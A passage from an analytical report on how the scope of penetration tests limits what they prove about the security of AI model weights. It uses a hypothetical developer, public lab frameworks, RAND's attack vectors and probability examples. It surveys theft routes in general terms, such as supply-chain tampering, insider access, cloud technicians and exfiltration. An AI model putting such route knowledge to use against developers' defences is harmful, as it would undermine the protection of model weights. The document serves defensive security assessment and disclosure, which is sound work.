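A developer has many suppliers besides its cloud provider, and a clause that excludes "third-party systems" rules out testing any of them. Anthropic's category of supply chain attacks includes attacks on cloud providers and tampering with outside software libraries and development tools.

In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, which analysed visits to OpenAI's website for software developers. The attacker took names, email addresses and account details belonging to some of OpenAI's customers. OpenAI said its own systems were secure and no passwords or chats had leaked, and it stopped using Mixpanel. The stolen data was far less sensitive than model weights, but it can make a phishing message or a call to a help desk more convincing.

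Outside code can bring an attacker closer to a developer's model weights. In December 2022, someone published a harmful package under the name of a component of PyTorch, software that many companies use to build AI models. For about five days, people who installed PyTorch's daily test version on Linux could receive the fake instead. It collected small files from their machines, including their keys for logging in to other computers. An attacker could use a researcher's key to log in to a training machine, although no public evidence links this attack to a theft of weights.

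Testers can imitate the PyTorch attack without involving a supplier. They put a harmless altered package into the developer's internal copy of a software library, then check whether the build system installs it and whether anyone notices. Attackers can also get in through contractors, as reportedly happened in the Mythos case. Testers can simulate this by starting from a contractor's account, with the consent of the contractor's employer if it owns the contractor's laptop.

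### Tests that need less from the provider

Tarnbrook can learn something about what a hostile technician could do by buying a server like the ones it rents. It installs its serving software with dummy weights and gives the testers full control of the hardware and the system software. They try to read the dummy weights from memory or trick the key server. The experiment leaves out the provider's guards, cameras and staff checks, but it shows how much Tarnbrook depends on them. If two testers succeed in a week, Tarnbrook needs strong evidence that nobody can spend a week alone with one of its rented servers.

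Tarnbrook can also test whether it would notice the provider's staff at work. It asks the provider to do routine maintenance on one of the machines Tarnbrook uses during an agreed month, without saying which day. Tarnbrook's security team then tries to identify the day from its own records. If the team can't, Tarnbrook is relying on the provider to report any misuse.

Testing the real hypervisor or control plane requires the provider's help. Tarnbrook could ask for a few machines that hold no other customer's data, with the provider's engineers watching and able to stop the test. The provider may well refuse a small customer, and Tarnbrook should record any refusal in the test documents.

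Tarnbrook's scope could then replace its fourth exclusion with more exact wording: "Testers may not attack the provider's hypervisor, control plane, staff or buildings. Tarnbrook's own cloud settings, permissions and keys are in scope. If testers find a flaw in the provider's services, they stop and report it, and Tarnbrook gives them access within its own account so that they can continue."

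## Comparing a test's scope with the developer's security promise

Tarnbrook promises to stop crime syndicates and insiders, but the scope of its security test lists systems and techniques. To compare the two, a reader has to work out which techniques those attackers would use and then check whether the testers could use them too.

1. Write down every kind of attacker that the developer claims to stop, and every kind it excludes.
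2. List the routes those attackers could take to the weights.
3. Mark each route as allowed, partly allowed, barred or not stated.

The developer's own list of threats is the best place to start step 2, because the developer can't dismiss those threats as far-fetched. RAND's 38 attack vectors can then fill any gaps in the list.

A comparison needs a separate "not stated" mark for any activity the developer hasn't said was allowed or banned in the test. Counting these activities as allowed would make a developer look better the less it disclosed, while counting them as banned would be unfair to a developer that ran a thorough test but kept the details private.

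The marks can't be added up to give a score. Suppose a company has four ways in, and a thief or a tester has an independent 20% chance of succeeding at each. Testers who may try only one have a 20% chance of getting in, so they will probably fail even though a thief who tries all four has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8^4).

### The attackers Anthropic said it would stop

Anthropic's May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections is a good document to practise on because it lists both attackers and routes. Anthropic introduced these protections with Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before deciding whether the model needed them. The report takes its list of attackers from the policy discussed in the previous section.

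| Anthropic promised to stop | Anthropic excluded |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unpublished flaws |
| Terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| State-sponsored groups using broad, untargeted attacks | Insiders whom a state has recruited or compromised |
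| Employees without access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have that access or can request it |

Anthropic said it excluded the state programmes and the ten or so groups because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. The protections were meant for a model that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and a state can hire its own experts. This reasoning is sound if the thief keeps the weights, but weaker if the thief sells or leaks them, since an amateur could then use the model.

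ASL-3 is different from RAND's SL3, which covers insiders with real access. Anthropic's ASL-3 promise excluded the employees best placed to take the weights and, on the broad reading disputed in the previous section, also excluded a cloud provider's staff.

### The routes, and what Anthropic disclosed about testing them

Anthropic then listed six attack vectors. The first four in the table below are ways for an intruder to get in. The fifth is how the intruder gets from that initial access to the weights, and the sixth is how the intruder takes the weights out.

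| Route | Who could use it, among the attackers Anthropic promised to stop | Did outside testers try it? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee devices: harmful files, phishing, stolen laptops | Criminal hackers, espionage teams | Not stated |
| Supply chain: software libraries, development tools, cloud providers | Criminal hackers, espionage teams | Not stated |
| Physical attacks: office break-ins, surveillance implants, coerced staff | Organised crime, espionage teams | Not stated |
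| Cloud-hosted systems: internet-facing servers, wrong settings | Almost anyone | Probably, at least in part |
| Turning limited access into wider access | Ordinary employees, anyone who has got in | Not stated |
| Sending the data out | Anyone who reaches the weights | Not stated |

The "probably" comes from Anthropic's remark that penetration testers and red-teamers probe its "infrastructure and product" for weaknesses that could compromise the protection of the weights. Those words suggest attacks on servers and software, but Anthropic also said that the testers carry out simulated attacks, which could cover much more. It did not list the permitted techniques or disclose the testers' starting point or results.

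The column of "not stated" entries makes the problem look worse than it is. Anthropic also consulted outside partners to check that its list of threats was complete, and used red-team exercises to find gaps in its controls. Outside auditors reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. But a design review can't show whether anyone followed the design, and Anthropic's account doesn't link any exercise to any of the six routes.

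Attacks that use coercion can be hard to classify. If a gang threatens a receptionist into opening a door, the attack clearly falls within Anthropic's promise. But if the gang threatens a researcher who can request access to the weights, the attacker is a criminal group, which Anthropic promised to stop, while the researcher belongs to a group Anthropic excluded. Readers should mark this kind of attack as disputed, and the developer should say whether its promise covers it.

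One exercise could fill the last two rows of the table. Testers would start with access to an ordinary employee's laptop, with a dummy weight file as their target. Anthropic may have done this, but the report doesn't show whether anyone attacked the company's egress limits or its two-person approval for access.

### What became of "broadly scoped" testing

The policy behind the report, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, had more to say about testing than the report did. It set out what Anthropic expected its audits to include:

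- an independent check of its threat modelling and risk assessment;
- an audit of a sample of its controls, to see whether they worked in practice;
- "periodic, broadly scoped, and independent testing" by well-known red-teamers who had won recognition in competitions.

Under the third item, the policy required Anthropic to "develop plans" for audits, with the expectation that those plans would include broad testing. Anthropic could meet this requirement with a good plan and no finished test, though people sometimes quote it as a commitment to finish such a test before releasing the model.

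It also didn't define "broadly scoped", which could mean a test of many systems using ordinary hacking, or a test of every route that Anthropic considered a threat. The second reading makes more sense for a policy about protecting weights, because a wide search of internet-facing servers provides little evidence about office break-ins. Under that reading, nobody outside Anthropic can tell from the May 2025 report whether Anthropic's tests qualified. Anthropic listed more frequent penetration testing among its next steps.

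Anthropic had been more specific seven months earlier, in a non-binding plan from October 2024 for its future ASL-3 safeguards, which is still displayed in its public log of the policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026). Under the plan, outside experts would simulate sophisticated attacks, including insider threats and tampering with the software supply chain. The plan also mentioned physical red-teaming and fake model weights to lure intruders. In May 2025 Anthropic confirmed that it used decoys, but not whether the insider, supply-chain or physical tests had taken place. If it had reported carrying out those tests, at least two more rows of the table could have changed from "not stated" to "allowed".

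Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, no longer includes the expectation of broadly scoped testing. Anthropic instead promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, and it summarises the security protections as "a number of noteworthy security controls". It may change the details as long as the measures stay at least as robust.

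In its log, Anthropic describes the next three updates as changes to capability thresholds, outside review and wording, and does not mention security tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest version as of late 2026. Its main headings are the same as those in version 3.0, and none of them concerns security testing.

Anyone writing about Anthropic in December 2026 should cite "broadly scoped" as a past expectation. Anthropic promised to maintain the protections that expectation belonged to, but this is a weak argument that the expectation survives, because a test only provides evidence about a protection and the promise covers the protections themselves.

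The promise itself is also less firm. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic "hopes and expects" that its measures will keep it highly protected against most attackers, but adds that it can't assure any specific level of effectiveness against future ones. This caveat is honest, because no company can guarantee how well it will withstand attacks that nobody has invented, but it gives readers less to hold the company to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi sums up the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

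Anthropic could now include details of testing in its Risk Reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months. Under version 3.0, these reports should describe its security measures and discuss how effective they are. Version 3.0 also provides for a third-party review about once a year. The reviewer only checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, and so could find full compliance without learning whether testers ever tried to enter a building.

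### Security claims that sound like test results

Some of Anthropic's more recent announcements are about misuse of its models, but they are easy to mistake for evidence about the security of the weights. In October 2026 the company completed a goal called "world-class internal red-teaming". Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes the goal as finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content. An automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. This result doesn't show whether a thief could copy the weights.

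Other announcements do concern the weights but don't specify the scope. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described steps the company had taken to build AI more carefully. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that these steps included delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the safeguards around its weights. Anthropic had also set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

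The large number could reflect a thorough search, poor security beforehand, or both. Amodei thinks it is typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry. But a search for software flaws doesn't test whether the help desk would reset a stranger's login. To use the figure in step 3, a reader would need to know which systems Anthropic searched and whether any of the 18,000 flaws could help an attacker reach the weights.

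A scope can also go out of date. In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform, because it is building more of its own data centres and running more of its software directly on hardware. A test from 2025 provides no evidence about data centres built later. But a developer that controls its own building can authorise a physical test there, which removes one of the best reasons for excluding such tests.

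### What other developers disclose

The safety frameworks that the other leading developers published in 2025 pose similar problems for readers. Companies revise these documents often, so the comparison below applies to the 2025 editions.

Microsoft came closest to describing a relevant test. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* called for advanced security red-teaming of high-risk models that simulates attackers trying to steal the weights, with outside testers "where appropriate". That is the right goal, though Microsoft didn't list the techniques the simulated attackers could use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* called for third-party auditors to check the company's security controls regularly, which they can do without attacking anything.

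Google DeepMind based the security recommendations in its *Frontier Safety Framework* on RAND's levels. This makes the first step fairly easy, since RAND specifies which attackers each level should stop. The levels don't help with the third step, because they don't show what testers tried.

xAI wrote in its *Risk Management Framework* that its security was good enough to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. This is a bold promise. Read literally, it covers a well-funded crime syndicate and perhaps a bribed employee, so a matching test would have to include phishing, physical entry and insider scenarios. Meta, in its *Frontier AI Framework*, promised to protect its riskiest models against hacking and theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. Since it named no attacker there, the comparison can't get past the first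 step.

None of the five developers set out a test scope in these documents, but Microsoft and OpenAI did tell readers what kind of checking to ask about. xAI made the strongest claim about its security, so it had the most to gain from showing how it tested that claim.

### Outside yardsticks

A developer may promise too little security, so it helps to compare the test's scope with what outsiders think the test should include. Of these outside views, RAND's benchmarks are the most specific.

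| Level | What RAND asks of testing | How Tarnbrook's scope compares |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Reviews by outside experts | Meets it: an outside firm does the test |
| SL3 | Physical testing, and elite red teams whose scenarios include insiders | Falls short: no entry to buildings, and testers start with no access |
| SL4 | Attempts to take the weights out | Partly there: testers use a dummy file, but only in staging |

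Tarnbrook promises SL3, so the middle row matters most, and its test fails on both counts there. The partial credit at SL4 doesn't make up for that. Adding the researcher's laptop and the daytime office test, as suggested earlier, would close much of both gaps.

RAND does not call for security tests to include attempted weight theft until SL4, but a developer at a lower level that relies on egress limits has good reason to include it sooner.

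RAND cannot enforce any of this. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is also voluntary, but it has more force because companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories agree to define which attackers their security is meant to stop, which in effect does the first step for the reader. Appendix 4.5 of the safety and security chapter calls for red-teaming of both network and physical access, and for testing the integrity of personnel.

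The appendix qualifies the red-teaming with the words "as appropriate". A signatory could argue that a physical test is inappropriate because another company owns its data centres. As with Tarnbrook, that argument wouldn't apply to the signatory's own offices. The code is still useful to someone negotiating a scope, because a developer that has signed it should be able to explain why it excluded physical entry or staff.

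American state laws are less specific. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. They must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. The law doesn't list the systems or techniques that a security test must include. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers reworked to follow California's law closely, also leaves the scope to the developer.

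California lets a developer remove details from its published framework to protect its security, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This is useful if the framework originally included the scope of the developer's tests, because readers can at least learn that something is missing. The rule doesn't cover details that the developer never wrote into the framework.

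Amodei wants federal law to go further. Mathur reports that Amodei's proposal would require testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and would let regulators block releases and even internal training if the risks were too high. Independent testers with legal backing would have less reason than a firm hoping for repeat business to accept a scope that makes the developer look secure. But the law would still have to specify what they may attack, because a mandatory penetration test that leaves out staff, buildings and the cloud provider has the same gaps as a voluntary one.

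### What a public summary has to state

Outsiders can make the comparison without the full test report if the developer publishes a page that covers the following.

- The promise in force at the time of the test, with the attackers it includes and excludes.
- The firm that did the work, the dates, the number of tester-days and any time lost to pauses.
- How many of the systems that hold real weights the testers could attack, out of how many in total.
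- Each technique and supplier that was off limits, with the reason.
- What access the testers had at the start, and any leg-up they received later.
- Whether they tried to get a file out, how large it was and where they tried it.
- Which defenders knew about the test, and whether the others noticed it.
- How far the testers got, and any change to the scope after the work began.

Developers are most likely to leave out the total in the third item. Without it, "The testers attacked our research storage" sounds thorough even if two other systems also hold the weights.

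Security firms already publish reports with much of this information about other products. The American firm Trail of Bits, for example, releases many of its reviews with the client's agreement. Its reports usually name the reviewers, give the effort in weeks of work, identify the exact software version and describe what the team examined. Many also have a "coverage limitations" section, which lists what the reviewers didn't get to or couldn't test. A section like that would be the most valuable addition to an AI developer's account of its security.

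Meta let Trail of Bits and NCC Group publish their reviews of WhatsApp's Private Processing, a system that runs AI features on people's messages without letting Meta read them. The reviews covered one product's design and software. A company-wide test that attempts to steal model weights involves more people and more secrets, so its public version would have to be less detailed. But Meta's example makes it harder for a large developer to claim that it can't let outsiders publish what they examined.

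For Tarnbrook's test, the summary could read as follows:

> Four outside testers spent six weeks trying to reach our main model's weights from the internet, starting with no access. We allowed them to attack one of the three systems that hold those weights. We did not allow them to deceive staff, enter buildings, touch our live training and serving clusters, or attack our cloud provider. They could try to send out a full-sized dummy file, but only from a copy of our production system. We promise protection against crime syndicates and insiders, but this test did not simulate an insider.

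Tarnbrook would then add the dates, the reasons and the result. Its marketing staff might object to the last sentence, but a customer could quickly work out what the test covered.

### Does publishing the exclusions help attackers?

Developers could object that a thief can use a list of exclusions to find defences nobody has tested, and that a thief with limited time will start there. Anthropic already redacts its roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. Its policy also lets it remove details from Risk Reports when someone could exploit them to cause harm.

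The objection is valid for some details. A developer shouldn't publish the name of a storage server that its testers skipped, the hours when its security team is small, or an unfixed flaw. It also shouldn't publish its exact egress limit, because a thief could stay just under it.

The case for keeping exclusions secret is much weaker for broad categories. Learning that Tarnbrook's testers couldn't phone the help desk doesn't help an attacker much, because he can phone it himself and see whether the trick works. Attackers already know about phishing, stolen laptops and bribery. Anthropic published its own list of six attack vectors in 2025, including coercion and office break-ins, and evidently thought this was safe. Marking each one "tested" or "not tested" would reveal somewhat more, since an attacker would learn where the company is less sure of its defences, though not whether those defences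 are weak.

If a developer believes that naming an exclusion would show thieves how to steal the weights, it should worry more about its defences than about the disclosure. It can test that route before publishing, and a delay of a few months also gives it time to fix what the testers found.

The commercial problem may be harder to solve. A developer that publishes four exclusions looks worse than a rival that had six and published none. Customers and regulators could respond by assuming that any undisclosed scope is narrow. That would be unfair to a few careful companies, but they could correct the impression at any time by publishing their scope.

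When details of a test's scope must stay secret, an independent person can read the full scope and tell the public whether the summary is fair. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to judge whether its redactions are reasonable and whether they hide anything important. Anthropic has to get a full review only when a report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and leaves out information that readers need. The reviewers must be experts in testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Judging a penetration test takes different skills, so a team reviewing weight protection would also need someone with those skills.

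Anthropic has since allowed more outside access. According to appdated's *Transparenz versus Geschäftsgeheimnisse*, six METR staff now work inside the company, with company laptops, desks in its offices and access to its internal development systems. Anthropic can ask METR to remove specific details for stated reasons, but it has no veto over what METR publishes about incidents or risks. METR's staff cannot see customer data or the design of the models.

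None of these terms specifically requires METR to examine how Anthropic scopes its security tests. Someone in that position could sensibly do this, and could confirm that the public list of exclusions is complete without publishing the contract. A weakness of the arrangement, which appdated also notes, is that the developer chooses who gets this access.

A smaller company such as Tarnbrook probably can't attract embedded evaluators. It could instead ask the testing firm to sign the public summary, because the firm already knows every exclusion and could confirm the list without revealing anything. The firm wants Tarnbrook's business next year, but it could lose other clients if it signed a misleading summary.

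## What the findings show about the weights

Suppose Tarnbrook's four testers finish their six weeks without reaching the weights. They found four flaws in internet-facing systems, but none got them into the internal network, and Tarnbrook has fixed all four. Its marketing staff want to announce, "Independent experts attacked Tarnbrook for six weeks and could not obtain our model weights, which confirms our SL3 security." The account of the test is true, but the test doesn't support the claim about SL3.

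### Why a break-in proves more than a failure

The four flaws were real regardless of what the contract excluded, but the testers' failure to get further is evidence only about the paths they could try. Herley (2016) explains in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a break-in shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because it may have a flaw that nobody has found yet. Geer and Harthorne, in *Penetration Testing*, call penetration testing at most a "science of insecurity" and argue that testers could show a system was secure only if they had a complete list of everything that might be wrong with it. RAND's list of attack vectors isn't complete, because RAND assumes that attackers also have methods unknown to security experts.

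The computer scientist Matt Bishop says that testers who find no flaws can claim only that the system is free of the particular flaws they searched for. Even this claim is a little too strong, since testers can look for a flaw and miss it.

SANS's *What's the point of application pen testing* notes that once a tester has exploited a flaw, developers can't dispute whether it was possible, only how hard it was. Similarly, in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo said that if a company gives testers extra access because a capable attacker would have it, the company can't later dismiss their success by pointing to that access.

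Tarnbrook can't extend its null result to the routes it excluded, because a thief needs only one complete route. Even an excellent firewall wouldn't stop a technician at the cloud provider, who never has to pass through it. This is why RAND warns that strong security against one category of attack doesn't protect a developer from the others.

### Counting what the scope removes

Comparing Tarnbrook's four exclusions with RAND's 38 attack vectors gives a rough idea of what the testers couldn't try.

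| RAND category | Vectors | Removed, strict reading | Removed, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| AI-specific attack vectors | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 7 | 7 |
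| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 38 | 10 | 18 |

The strict reading covers what the exclusions name or plainly imply. The ban on deceiving staff rules out social engineering. The ban on entering buildings rules out the seven physical vectors, although one of them, access to devices in other locations, is debatable because the contract doesn't mention laptops outside the office.

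The fourth exclusion removes two supply chain vectors: attacks through services and equipment the developer uses, and attacks through vendors with access to its information. Tarnbrook has other suppliers, but the cloud provider is the most important example of both. The third supply chain vector, tampering with outside code, remains because Tarnbrook's code and build systems are in scope.

The broad reading adds two categories that the contract doesn't mention. Human intelligence includes bribery and extortion, which testers would not attempt without explicit permission. It also includes getting an accomplice hired, though that could count under the strict reading because it involves deceiving whoever does the hiring.

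Nontrivial access covers side-channel attacks, wiretaps and reaching isolated networks. These would usually require testers to put equipment near a machine, share the provider's hardware with it or tap someone else's line. Some side-channel attacks require less, so another reader could reasonably leave one or two of these vectors in scope.

The totals are therefore approximate, and they don't measure risk. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND, 2024) scores each vector for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single attempt has up to a 20% chance of success, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. For crime syndicates and insiders, whom Tarnbrook promises to stop, social engineering scores 5 and a military takeover scores 1, but the totals count them equally.

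Expanding illegitimate access, which means turning a small foothold into wider permissions, is the only other vector that scores 5 for these attackers. Tarnbrook's contract bans one of the two easiest vectors and gives testers no initial access, so they can try the other only if they break in first.

Leaving out the vectors that a crime syndicate would probably fail at doesn't solve the problem. Nine vectors score 1 for this class in the score table, although the study's text gives eight. Of the other 29, Tarnbrook's exclusions remove six on the strict reading and 11 on the broad one. Even the six are a significant loss because they include social engineering.

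The third exclusion, which keeps testers away from the live clusters, also adds nothing to either total because it removes targets rather than kinds of attack. Yet those clusters hold two of the three real copies of the weights. "Incorrect configuration", for example, counts as available because testers can look for mistakes in the office network and in staging, even though they can't check the live clusters, the machines that matter most.

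### A probability example

A small model shows how much a null result should change someone's mind. All the inputs are invented.

A thief can reach Tarnbrook's weights through the network, the staff or the cloud provider. Each route is open with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A thief who uses the network or the staff must also get past a last barrier, such as the second person's approval for access to the weights. The barrier fails with probability 0.5. Someone inside the provider can avoid the barrier by reading the weights from memory.

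1. The chance that the network route, the staff route or both are open is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.
2. The chance that this happens and the barrier also fails is 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.255.
3. The chance that a thief can't get in this way and the provider route is closed too is 0.745 × 0.7 = 0.52.
4. The chance that a thief can reach the weights is therefore 1 − 0.52 = 0.48.

Now suppose testers check the network, and would find an opening 80% of the time if one existed. They find nothing. Either the route is closed (probability 0.7) or it is open and they missed it (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06). The chance that the network route is open therefore falls from 0.3 to 0.06 ÷ (0.7 + 0.06), or about 0.08.

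That is a big improvement for the network, but the chance that a thief can reach the weights falls only from 0.48 to 0.42. If the testers had checked the barrier instead, the chance that it fails would drop from 0.50 to 0.17, and the chance that a thief can reach the weights would drop to 0.36.

| What the testers checked without finding a weakness | Chance that a thief can reach the weights |
|---|---|
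| Nothing | 0.48 |
| Network | 0.42 |
| Barrier | 0.36 |
| Network and barrier | 0.34 |
| Provider | 0.31 |
| Network, barrier and provider | 0.13 |

A test that omits the provider route cannot bring the figure below 0.30. Even if perfect testers showed that the network and staff routes were closed and the barrier was sound, a thief would still have a 30% chance of an open route through the provider.

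Leaving out the staff, by contrast, can make fairly little difference. Adding a staff test to the last row would lower the figure from 0.13 to 0.10. The barrier test already accounts for most of the reduction, because anyone who deceives a member of staff still has to get past the barrier.

The 80% is also a guess, and often an optimistic one. If the testers would find an opening in the network only 40% of the time, finding none lowers the overall figure only to 0.46, which hardly justifies six weeks' pay. Tarnbrook could estimate the rate by planting harmless weaknesses and counting how many the testers find. But if they find eight out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

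### When the routes depend on each other

The floor of 0.30 assumes that the state of the network carries no information about the provider. That may be wrong, because a company that is careful about one thing tends to be careful about others.

Suppose half of all developers are careful, with each route open 10% of the time, and half are careless, with each route open 50% of the time. The average is still 30%. Before any test, the chance that a thief can reach the weights is 0.44. If testers check the network with an 80% chance of detecting an open route and find nothing, the developer is more likely to be a careful one, and the chance that a thief can reach the weights falls to 0.35. The chance that the provider route is open also falls, from 0.30 to 0.26, although nobody tested that route.

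This is the best case for drawing wider conclusions from a narrow test, and it works in both directions. If the testers find a way in through the network, the chance that the provider route is open rises to 0.43. But for Tarnbrook, the link between the two is probably weak. The provider is a different company with its own staff, so the care Tarnbrook's engineers take doesn't protect the provider's buildings. A link between the network and Tarnbrook's own help desk is more plausible.

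Dependence between the routes can also make a clean result raise the estimated risk. A developer with a limited budget may secure one route by neglecting another. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 90% chance that exactly one of the three routes is open, with each equally likely, and a 10% chance that none is. Each route still has a 30% chance of being open. A clean network test now raises the chance that the provider route is open from 0.30 to 0.39, and the chance that a thief can reach the weights from 0.60 to 0.63. This happens because the clean result makes the weakness less likely to be in the network and more likely to be in one of the other two routes, of which the provider route is the more dangerous.

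Real developers are unlikely to be this extreme. But a company that buys a network test every year and never tests its help desk probably spends its security budget in the same lopsided way.

A developer can also exclude a system because it is weak, for example because it failed an earlier test. Readers then have reason to assume that the excluded system is more likely to offer a route to the weights than the systems testers were allowed to attack.

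### What the test can still show

Exclusions weaken claims about specific flaws the least. Tarnbrook can say that its testers found four flaws and that it fixed them, preferably after the testers have tried them again. It can also look for similar mistakes elsewhere. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, treats this as a separate stage of testing, which comes after testers have guessed where flaws might be and confirmed them, and before the flaws are eliminated. If one of Tarnbrook's four flaws was an old login page that nobody had switched off, Tarnbrook's own staff should check whether the live clusters have one too, since the testers couldn't.

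Claims about a control that several routes share can also remain valid, because a thief who takes any of those routes reaches it. The approval check on research storage is one such control. Testers with a researcher's laptop can attack it without phoning the help desk, and what they learn applies equally to a thief who did phone. Tarnbrook gave its testers no starting access and they didn't get in, so its result matches the "Network" row of the table and provides no evidence about the approval check.

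A good result for a shared control in research storage applies to the live serving cluster only if both use the same software to approve access. The result also doesn't cover routes that avoid the control, such as the one through the provider.

Schneier (2007), in *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?*, argues that good security needs protection, detection and response. A test can measure detection and response even when it excludes the easiest ways in, as long as the testers do something the defenders should notice. Suppose testers on a researcher's laptop copy 50 gigabytes from a shared drive and Tarnbrook's security team takes three days to respond. Tarnbrook has learned that its team is slow, regardless of how the testers got the laptop.

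Good results for detection are harder to interpret. Nevo has heard organisations say that their testers always get in but that the defenders always catch them. He points out that companies often judge testers on how far they get, so the testers have little reason to stay hidden. Catching them is therefore weak evidence that the defenders would catch a thief who was trying to avoid detection. A good result would be more convincing if the contract paid testers a bonus for staying undetected.

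Tarnbrook's own result provides little evidence about detection, because its testers never got inside. The security team could only have noticed attempts from the internet, which most companies see every day.

### What it can't show

The marketing claim covers overall resistance to theft and a RAND security level. The exclusions are enough to keep the test from supporting either conclusion. Both would be hard to support even with a test that had no exclusions, because the testers are so much less capable than the attackers.

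*Conference Report*, an account of a 1996 meeting on computer assurance, describes an experiment in which researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden tried to measure security by the effort needed to break in. They asked students to attack a system, and the times to a breach appeared to follow an exponential distribution with an average of four hours. In such a distribution, the chance of a breach in the next hour stays the same however long the attackers have already spent.

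Four testers working 40 hours a week for six weeks put in 960 hours. If breaking into Tarnbrook took an average of 320 hours of skilled work, the testers would fail about 5% of the time (e^−3). Their failure is therefore fairly good evidence that breaking in takes more than 320 hours on average, at least by the routes they could try.

SL3 should stop ten experienced professionals who work for several months. In three months, they would put in about 5,200 hours, so they would almost certainly get in if the average time needed were 320 hours. The average would have to be about 49,000 hours to keep their chance of success below 10%. To show that with the same confidence, testers would have to work for about 148,000 hours without getting in, which is roughly 70 people working for a year.

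Real testers usually find the easy flaws first and then slow down, so these figures are only rough. But Tarnbrook's test is about 150 times too small, and a better model is unlikely to close that gap.

Developers can make up some of the difference by giving testers advantages. Besides a leg-up, Nevo suggests explaining how the security system works, so that testers don't spend months working it out, and giving them a few "cards", each of which lets them declare that they have overcome a difficult system and move on. If testers with three cards and a researcher's laptop still can't reach the weights, Tarnbrook will have much better evidence than it has now. It still couldn't claim SL3 on that basis alone, because the level also depends on measures that attacks don't test, such as limiting the number of people with access.

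### Do narrow tests justify confidence?

Security experts have argued about this for decades. Schneier defends deliberately narrow tests. He would look mostly for the critical flaws that attackers exploit most often, because a company that has one needs to fix it. He sees no point in paying testers to prove that they can get in eventually, since with enough time and money they will. On this view, Tarnbrook should have wanted the list it got of four things to repair.

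*Beyond the Badness-ometer*, an article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, adds that penetration tests suit networks well because experts know how a network should look. For example, a firewall should block certain connections, and servers should run up-to-date software. ISACA's *The Validity of Penetration Tests* makes a related case for testing controls that are already installed. Unlike a badly hung door, a mistake in the software that manages logins is invisible until someone tries the software.

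These are good reasons to run a network test, but they support confidence only in the network. The same article in Dr. Dobb's compares automated tests of software to a gauge that runs from "Deep Trouble" to "Who Knows". Nevo worries that a poor test makes a company feel secure without finding what it needs to find. An article by the computing association USENIX compares a penetration test to a bank manager's check of the doors, windows and safes before going home, which won't stop the assistant manager from giving the key to a relative.

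Even a mathematical proof has this problem, although it covers every case within its assumptions, which no test can do. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, describes how researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, let information flow only where its security policy allowed. Five years later, Spectre, a flaw in processors, violated that property. The proof had covered the channels that programs use to store data, but Spectre leaked information through a side channel.

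The American government's old rating scheme for secure computers suggests a sensible middle position, in which a clean penetration test is necessary for a high rating but not sufficient. Weissman explains that a system could get one of the higher ratings only if testers finished a penetration test without finding any security flaws. The scheme also required other evidence, such as design documents, which the testers could check for mistakes.

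The critics are right about Tarnbrook's marketing sentence. A reader who learns that experts "could not obtain our model weights" will probably become much more confident that the weights are safe, but in the invented example, a clean network test justified a change of only six percentage points. The test itself did no harm, and Schneier's argument for running it still holds.

Critics can also claim too much. Herley shows that the claim "a developer that hasn't done this is insecure" can't be refuted, just as the claim that a system is secure can't be proved. If no theft happens, the critic can reply that it hasn't happened yet. Herley says he has used a six-character, lowercase password at a major online shop for 15 years without trouble. Someone who objects to an exclusion should therefore explain why the excluded route is plausible for the attackers the developer promises to stop, which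 is easy for social engineering and very hard for a military takeover.

### Rewriting the claim

*Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* describes a way to organise this kind of reasoning. An author breaks a large claim into smaller ones, links each to its evidence, and states the conditions and assumptions that the link depends on. Here is the method applied to Tarnbrook's marketing sentence.

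| Part of the sentence | Evidence | Condition or gap |
|---|---|---|
| "Independent experts" | An outside firm did the work | The firm may want to be hired again |
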